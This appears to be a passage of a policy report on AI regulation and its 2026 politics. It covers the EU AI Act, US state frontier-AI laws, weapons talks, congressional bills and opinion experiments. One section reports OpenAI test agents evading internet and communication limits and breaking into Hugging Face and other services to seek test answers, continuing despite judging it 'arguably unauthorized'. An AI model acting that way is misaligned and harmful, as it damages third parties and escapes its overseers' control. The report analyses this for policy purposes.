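| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, audits a year later | Audit |

### The European Union's AI Act

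The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It mostly sorts AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as inferring workers' emotions in most circumstances. It classes systems for some other uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, as high-risk and allows them under certain conditions. Most developers of high-risk systems check for themselves that they meet these conditions, so the Act does not require a licence.

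One condition is that people can oversee the system while it runs. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the oversight must match the system's risks and level of autonomy. The person in charge must be able to reverse the system's output and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar, in effect a kill switch.

But Article 14 generally doesn't require anyone to approve each action. A recruitment system could sort a thousand applications overnight, as long as someone could follow what it was doing and stop it. The article requires approval only when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must then confirm the match before anyone acts on it, and governments can exempt the police and border authorities.

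The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, is older but goes further for some decisions. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan. It allows exceptions, including when the person explicitly consents.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which most AI agents run on. Developers must document how they built the model. Models trained with more than 10^25 calculations are presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code published in July 2025 explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

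These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU created this power in 2024, without waiting for an accident. It is the closest the Act comes to a general restriction on frontier models (the most capable general models of their time), but the Commission has to use it case by case. The Act also generally does not cover testing before release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

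### A postponement and a new ban

The human-oversight duty was due to apply to uses such as hiring and lending from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it and the other high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, but the European Parliament and the member governments had approved it in June, so the break-in did not influence the delay.

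The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more costly than expected. The delay also gives companies a reason to release high-risk systems before the rules begin, because systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

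The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. The EU postponed by a year or more duties meant to prevent harm, but banned within months a product that had already humiliated many people. Visible victims probably explain part of the difference, but the ban also depended less on technical standards, and few companies would defend the product.

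The Omnibus weakened only parts of the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the existing bans and the rules for general-purpose models stayed in place. The Commission's AI Office also gained sole authority over most AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, which should include many agents. An annex of codes for testing bodies lists "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies".

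### California's veto and its sequel

California's SB 1047 would have directly restricted frontier models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a kill switch before training began, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. They would not have needed a licence to release a model. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the state could have sued them if they broke the rules.

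The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered large models even in harmless uses and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The center had reason to be disappointed because its political arm had sponsored SB 1047, but the description is fair. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and report critical safety incidents. It protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't require a kill switch or ban any releases.

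Under SB 53, catastrophic risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. California's legislators had therefore foreseen autonomous cyberattacks nine months before the break-in, and had required companies to explain how they would manage the risk.

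Besides requiring disclosure, SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own published framework, so a voluntary promise not to release a dangerous model becomes binding. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), adds that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

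### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a frontier model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble SB 53, and the rewrite removed the prohibition.

Before any accident had happened, two state legislatures voted for a conditional ban on release, and in both states the governor stopped it. Legislators may be more willing than governors to restrict AI early. They may also have voted for more than they wanted because they expected the governor to bargain.

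DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement but is otherwise very similar to the California and New York laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, beginning in 2028. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company that must be audited, $3 million is at most about 0.6% of annual revenue. Because the penalties are fines, a failed audit would not by itself keep a model off the market.

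The bill met almost no opposition in the legislature, passing the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026 (AnIntent, 2026, citing NBC News). Evidently, legislators can agree on audits and disclosure before an accident happens. These legislators had two existing laws to copy, which made the bill easier to write and defend. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois's coverage of the signing (Dougherty, 2026).

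### Disclosure as a first step

None of the three state laws specifies what an agent may do without a person's approval. Defenders of these laws see disclosure as preparation for later rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without halting a useful technology. This partly answers Casper and colleagues' complaint that governments cannot wait for evidence that no one is required to collect.

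Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and finds that the law matches them only partially or vaguely. It also questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

Disclosure reduces danger only if someone can act on what is disclosed. California's DMV could halt Waymo's freeway rides, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to halt a model whose safety report looks alarming. The European Commission has that power over general-purpose models, so the EU is better placed than the three states to respond quickly to an incident that warns of worse harm.

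### The evidence behind the laws

The EU's AI rules first addressed harms from simpler kinds of AI. In 2018 reporters revealed that Amazon had abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down women's applications. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned after its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The AI Act's preamble warns that hiring systems may perpetuate discrimination. Its passages on general-purpose models rely more on forecasts, including that models might copy themselves or interfere with critical infrastructure.

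Supporters of SB 1047 also relied mainly on forecasts and expert opinion. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed a letter supporting the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies backed it in a separate statement. Newsom was objecting to this kind of argument when he demanded empirical evidence.

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report appeared in June 2025. It recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and legislators put them into SB 53. The experts cited developers' own tests, some of which showed models getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons. They also argued that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from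 the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a supporter who said the report showed that policymakers must act quickly against "foreseeable risks".

Europe responded to harms from other kinds of AI with bans and conditions, while the United States responded to forecasts and tests mostly with disclosure. The difference in evidence is probably not the only reason, because the EU regulates many products more strictly than the United States does. The EU also banned scoring citizens on their social behaviour, although hardly anyone in Europe was doing it. Like the bans on human cloning, that ban was easy to adopt because few people wanted the technology.

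### What ChatGPT's release changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months an estimated 100 million people were using it. The public and politicians therefore discovered what AI could do at about the same time. Birkland considers this shared discovery an important feature of focusing events, although he had in mind events that cause or reveal harm, and no disaster accompanied ChatGPT's release.

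In Europe, ChatGPT changed a bill that already existed, much as the elixir deaths of 1937 changed the American drug bill. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Member governments had started to discuss such rules before ChatGPT appeared, but their joint position, adopted six days after its release, left the details for later. The European Parliament proposed detailed duties in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final rules that December.

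Governments with existing powers moved faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing a data leak and the lack of age checks. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. That August, China began requiring companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This requirement is close to a licence, but its main purpose is to control what chatbots tell people rather than what agents do.

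The United States had no comparable bill ready. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, but Congress created no such agency. That October, President Biden ordered developers of such models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This fits Kingdon's view that attention alone does not produce a law.

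ChatGPT's effect is hard to isolate. In March 2023 OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, and thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Both appeals might have attracted much less attention if millions of people had not recently tried a chatbot.

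### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have also discussed limits on autonomy itself. Since 2014, they have held talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they banned blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input.

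The experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), contains two main ideas. The first is that countries should not make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, which adds little because using such weapons would already be illegal. The second is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed, which could limit autonomy but is open to interpretation. One army might count approving a list of targets in the morning as control, while another might require a person to watch every strike.

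The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At the review conference in November, seven countries proposed starting treaty negotiations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years developing an international instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The talks had therefore produced no new limit on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, though a treaty was still possible.

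Most governments want more than this. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement. The laser ban passed under the same rule because the United States stopped opposing a ban on a weapon its forces did not need. Armies want autonomous weapons, however, partly to reduce their own casualties.

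It may also be too late to act before these weapons do harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports activists' claims that armies in some conflicts have already used drones able to strike targets independently. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and the countries that build the most advanced autonomous weapons might likewise stay out of a treaty on them.

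## What changed after AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

Between July and early December 2026, AI companies paused some of their work, officials opened investigations, and members of Congress proposed limits on advanced AI. California adopted two laws on AI audits, but Congress passed nothing that limits what an AI agent may do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. It had meant to stop the agents from reaching the internet or contacting each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around both limits, shared what they learned and went looking for the test answers on other companies' computers. They broke into Hugging Face over several days, starting on 10 July. An experimental model that OpenAI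 never planned to release did most of this, and nobody had directed it to attack anyone.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the right answer, but their reasoning relied on the false assumption that the test also checked how they had found it. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, but the attack continued.

The known damage fell far short of serious harm. The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public page. They also got into one account on each of four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's customers lost no data. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a breakdown of essential services.

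Whether the attack was a near miss depends on how much luck was involved. Hugging Face's security team detected the agents and stopped them, which suggests its defences worked. But the agents were only looking for test answers, and agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could probably have done far more damage. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

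The reassuring facts came out first. On 21 July OpenAI stressed that the models had been pursuing a narrow testing goal. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's account as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Five weeks later OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and disclosed that in late May some of its staff had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put these signs in its headline, but people who had stopped following the story by then would have heard only the milder version.

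Outsiders cannot fully check OpenAI's account of the earlier weeks. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis on the same day. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and June.

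Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. Anthropic's case resembled OpenAI's, since its models got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Another incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. None of these incidents caused mass harm.

### A resignation and a call to slow down

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving the AI industry. He accused both companies of racing ahead irresponsibly and said people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon's post drew over 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic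 insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

AI researchers had given similar warnings since 2023, but this one got a broader response. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that politicians who do not often join debates about AI responded to it. The News International attributes the broader response to Hubinger, because lawmakers could not easily dismiss a warning that a serving Anthropic employee had confirmed within hours. The summer's incidents may have mattered as much. Warnings about losing control of AI were forecasts in 2023, but by September 2026 OpenAI had just admitted losing control of some agents for more than a week. The resignation and the break-in came so close together that nobody can say how the public would have reacted to either one alone.

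The companies' leaders then asked for a slowdown themselves. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies wanting to slow down could do so without the government.

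It is less clear how much regulation the companies would accept, since supporting a slower pace in general is easier than letting an official impose one. Newsquawk reported at the end of July, citing Punchbowl News, that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a Senate bill (*US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*). Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of AI risks, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a lasting power to seek orders against developers.

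### Responses up to 4 December

| Type | Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Company pause | July and August | OpenAI locks away the model behind the break-in and delays some large training runs |
| Company pause | 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| Company pause | 31 August | Anthropic reports that it paused some riskier training and outside cyber tests |
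| Company pause | By 25 September | OpenAI says it will pause training of its most capable models after another agent evades internet controls |
| Shelved release | 28 September | Reports emerge that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October |
| Investigation | 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in |
| Investigation | 30 September | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirms an inquiry into several AI companies |
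| Voluntary step | 25 September | The United States announces a dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents |
| Voluntary step | 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign an accord at the White House |
| Binding law | 9 September | California announces a new law on AI auditors, one of two audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 |

The company pauses are the strongest responses in the table, since a pause in development is at the top of the ladder. But the companies chose to pause and can resume without anyone's permission. The pauses do show that developers can stop work quickly when they judge the danger to be high enough, which weakens any claim that a short halt is impractical.

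The White House accord relies on the companies too. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about internal and external auditors, although it leaves room for regulation later. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that missed that deadline would break a public promise to the president, but apparently would not break any law.

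The administration also has a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that the White House had shown an outline to a few companies but had not published the details by September. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, and the group Protect Democracy sued to get them. Until the details are public, outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever kept a model off the market.

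Investigations can uncover facts and lead to limits, but they do not impose them. Hawley asked for answers by 1 October and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". His subcommittee cannot order a company to stop, but the FTC can take companies to court. Outside the United States, Australia opened an inquiry and the European Union sent requests for information. The EU requests could lead to binding action without a new law, because the Commission can already restrict general-purpose models.

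California's two laws are binding, but they mostly regulate the people who check AI. SB 813 has a state agency designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling or carrying out the audits the law covers. LaCasse gives 1 January 2028 as the date in SB 813 and 1 January 2029 as the deadline for the register. An AI agent that broke into another company would not violate either law. Neither law requires a kill switch, which SB 1047 would have required two years earlier.

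### The bills in Congress

None of the main federal proposals had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Strongest limit | When it appeared | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary may halt a model in an emergency | Draft in June, introduced 23 July | Revised version published |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Required kill switch, and shutdown on government orders | 23 July | Still a bill |
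| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence, plus a pause | Announced 3 September | Still a bill |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | None, only security standards for using agents | Announced 9 September | Still a proposal |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Required kill switch under the company's control | By 16 September | Fast-track attempt blocked |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz talks | Government tests, perhaps court orders against release | Under way before July | At a standstill by 29 September |
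| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | By 4 December | Still a bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government may block release and slow development | By 4 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports. The commerce secretary could suspend a developer's work after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Covering internal use matters because the agents in July were using a model that OpenAI had not released. But the secretary could not have halted the July break-in, because OpenAI did not know about it until it was over.

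The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar limitation. It would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and began to do so on 19 July when a security alert led it to investigate. In the weeks before, it had not understood what they were doing. A kill switch would be more useful against an agent that people had noticed but could not otherwise stop.

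The Stop Rogue AI Act is much weaker but addresses what went wrong more directly. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. As described so far, it would not ban anyone from using an agent. Two other bills would make developers or operators liable for hacking by their agents, so the victims could sue a company in OpenAI's position.

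Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to enter secured systems without permission, which the July agents had already shown. Others include speeding up AI research and continuing to run when a person tries to switch the system off. How widely the ban applied would depend on how many criteria a model had to meet.

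Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried a quicker route on 16 September by asking the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent. Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended rule might cover search engines and medical software, as News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the danger instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. Their disagreement was an example of the evidence dilemma, and requiring unanimous consent gave the advantage to the side that wanted to wait.

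The most powerful sponsors were Senate Majority Leader John Thune, fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a draft that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The senators were also discussing how courts might block unsafe models and whether to stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September without an agreed text. Cruz said a committee vote could not take place before the election.

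Stricter proposals appeared after the elections. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, in effect a licence. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. It would also let an agency limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the new bills, and it has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

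Congress did pass a law that affects AI, but it is an energy-permitting act that supporters expect to speed up construction of data centres, power lines and other projects. The House approved it 249–176 on 1 December, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Large technology users would help to pay for grid upgrades. Legislators were also trying to use the annual defence bill to tighten limits on selling AI chips to China. Lau and colleagues link the momentum for this to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy, so rogue agents had little to do with it.

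### Which measures came before the break-in?

Lawmakers had started on many of these measures before anyone outside OpenAI knew about its agents. In April, Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reported that both chambers were doing more work on AI and that Obernolte expected to publish another bill within weeks. He and Trahan released their draft in June (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

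Members of Congress introduced two AI bills two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, but work on both had probably begun before the admission. Obernolte and Trahan's announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), says that they developed the FRONTIER Act from a broader framework. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, and two days is very little time to write a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party.

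California legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in February 2025. In the week Coxon resigned, Governor Newsom's office announced that he had signed an audit law, but the legislature had passed it before then. The FTC inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. These measures would probably have gone ahead in some form even if the agents had never escaped.

The Senate talks are harder to classify. According to LaCasse, people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that the resignation was the main motive for the bill. The News International credits Coxon's post with bringing the three senators together. But Thune had said in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while". *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Klobuchar promised on 30 July to advance the bill straight after the August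 recess. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

The resignation therefore cannot explain why the bill existed, but it may explain why the senators tried to finish it in September. Semafor's sources may have been describing the motive for that final push. Even so, an insider's warning seems to have moved these negotiators more than the hacking had, because they had already known about the break-in for seven weeks.

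Other sponsors did mention the agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, and Hawley wrote to OpenAI about it. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, several days before Coxon's warning, so the resignation cannot have prompted it. OpenAI sought national rules after some of its agents had gone rogue, and its stated reasons included concern that AI could speed up its own development.

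The FRONTIER Act also became stricter between June and December. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's later version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosures and audits for AI that helps to build new AI. The break-ins may have influenced these changes, but Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the meantime, and Trahan no longer needed to keep the support of Obernolte, who had not signed on to the revised bill by early December. The stricter bill is therefore poor evidence of the break-ins' effect.

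### How the incidents score as warnings

Analysts who favour a halt to superintelligence work have set out eight conditions for an effective warning shot. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly met three of them.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened |
| Timely | Yes | It came before any agent had caused serious harm |
| Visceral | No | Nobody was hurt, and most of the damage was to computer systems the public never sees |
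| Sudden | Partly | The attack took days, but the full story took six weeks |
| Unexpected | Partly | OpenAI called it unprecedented, yet California law already mentioned autonomous cyberattacks |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI confirmed within days that its own models were responsible |
| Backlash | Partly | Some politicians wanted AI development to stop, while both companies wanted more AI for defenders |
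| Available response | Partly | Bills existed, but none had enough support |

The break-ins were unusually easy to attribute because OpenAI published a detailed report about its own models. It could do so partly because the agents had left written reasoning on its systems. Someone attacking with a freely available model might leave no such record.

The rating for backlash could be lower. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that every defender should have broad access to AI. OpenAI likewise argued that capable models should help security teams find weaknesses first. Polls showed that opinion barely changed over the summer. The case for a backlash is somewhat stronger if the other incidents are counted together with the Hugging Face incident, because repeated failures by several companies to contain their agents are harder to blame on one company's mistakes.

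Coxon's resignation was not an AI accident, so it does not fit the list well. But anyone could understand a researcher giving up his career because he thought people might die, while few could follow how agents had moved through a package server during the break-in. His warning contained no new evidence of what AI can do, but it may have changed how politicians interpreted the evidence they already had.

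### Fast politics, few limits

People who think a warning can work without anyone being hurt can cite the speed of the response. Within five months of an incident that injured nobody, members of both parties had proposed kill switches, licensing and a government power to block dangerous models. House members founded an AI safety caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Leading companies asked for regulation and stopped some of their own training. Cruz, who had spent much of the previous year trying to prevent states from regulating AI, was negotiating federal oversight.

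Cruz's change is smaller than it looks, because the Senate draft might also have blocked some state laws. Much of the other activity has older origins, and introducing a bill commits its sponsor to very little. Roll Call reported in September that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support, and AP reported in December that there was still no consensus on what a final law should contain.

The opposite reading is that the incidents produced almost no binding limits. No federal proposal was adopted, the White House accord was voluntary, and California's laws dealt with assessments and auditors. In December, an American company could still legally run the test that had gone wrong in July, as long as it broke no existing law on computer intrusion, privacy or disclosure. It would mostly decide for itself what safeguards to use.

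This reading is accurate about the law, but five months is a short time in which to judge Congress. Congress took about eight months to pass a law after the elixir poisonings and more than a year after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though both did visible damage, so a slower response to the break-in would not be surprising. If the new Congress also passes nothing in 2027, there will be a much stronger case that harmless incidents do not lead to limits.

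The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in June 2027 and Trump signed it, those measures would apply from December 2028.

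## What evidence changes the public's mind about AI?

Poll results barely changed over the summer of 2026, although AI agents had broken into real computer systems. Either such news does not persuade people, or few heard it. Experiments can help tell which explanation is right, because researchers control what each participant sees. So far, they suggest that a short text can change how people see AI's risks but has much less effect on their support for restricting AI. Few researchers have checked whether either change lasts.

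Randomised experiments give the best evidence of what changes opinions. Surveys taken before and after an event are weaker evidence, because the people who attend may differ from the general public and may say what the organisers hope to hear. Correlations are weaker still, because a belief can be more common among supporters of regulation without causing their support.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

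Critics of extinction warnings say these warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three randomised online experiments between February and June 2024. Of their 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about its present harms, some read about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

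The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In May, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In June, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

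Worrying about one danger therefore does not seem to make people worry less about others. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that extinction talk could still divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention from other dangers. The headline experiments are also better evidence about worry than about support for policy, since someone who finds a catastrophe slightly more plausible may still not want a law to prevent it.

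### From beliefs to policy

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, measured beliefs and policy support in the same experiment. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its energy use and emissions, or nothing. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100, and the table shows how far each text moved the average answer.

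| Outcome | Negative text | Positive text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | −10.5 | +1.8 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | −6.3 | +15.4 |

The negative text changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. Support was already fairly high, at 41.7 among people who read nothing, which left less room for a rise. The 5.4-point rise in support is also uncertain. The researchers had predicted a rise and tested only for one. If they had tested for a change in either direction, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would have been about 5.4%, just above the usual 5% limit.

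The positive text had its largest policy effect on subsidies, probably because the text and the subsidy were both about saving energy in buildings. A story about an AI agent that acted without permission might likewise increase support for a rule requiring human approval more than it increases support for AI regulation in general.

### Working for an algorithm

In February 2023, researchers tested whether being rejected by a machine is more persuasive than reading about one. They invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs, and 1,502 finished the study. The workers first said how much they supported using algorithms instead of people for government decisions, such as granting parole, allocating food stamps or placing police patrols.

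The workers could then be assigned to a job paying $3 or a duller one paying $1. Some, chosen at random, were told that an algorithm had assigned them, and the rest were told that a named member of staff had. In fact, everyone did the same work, rating eight expert comments. Each worker was randomly assigned to see mostly comments favourable to AI, mostly comments unfavourable to AI, or mostly comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, an apparently different employer asked the workers about government algorithms again.

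Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to these opinions, whether or not the worker got the better job. Workers assigned by the algorithm did notice it. They were less satisfied and put in less effort, and one protested that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". Personal experience may therefore change how people behave towards AI without changing what they want governments to do about it. But being assigned a job by an algorithm once is a mild experience compared with losing money to an AI agent or relying on one for months.

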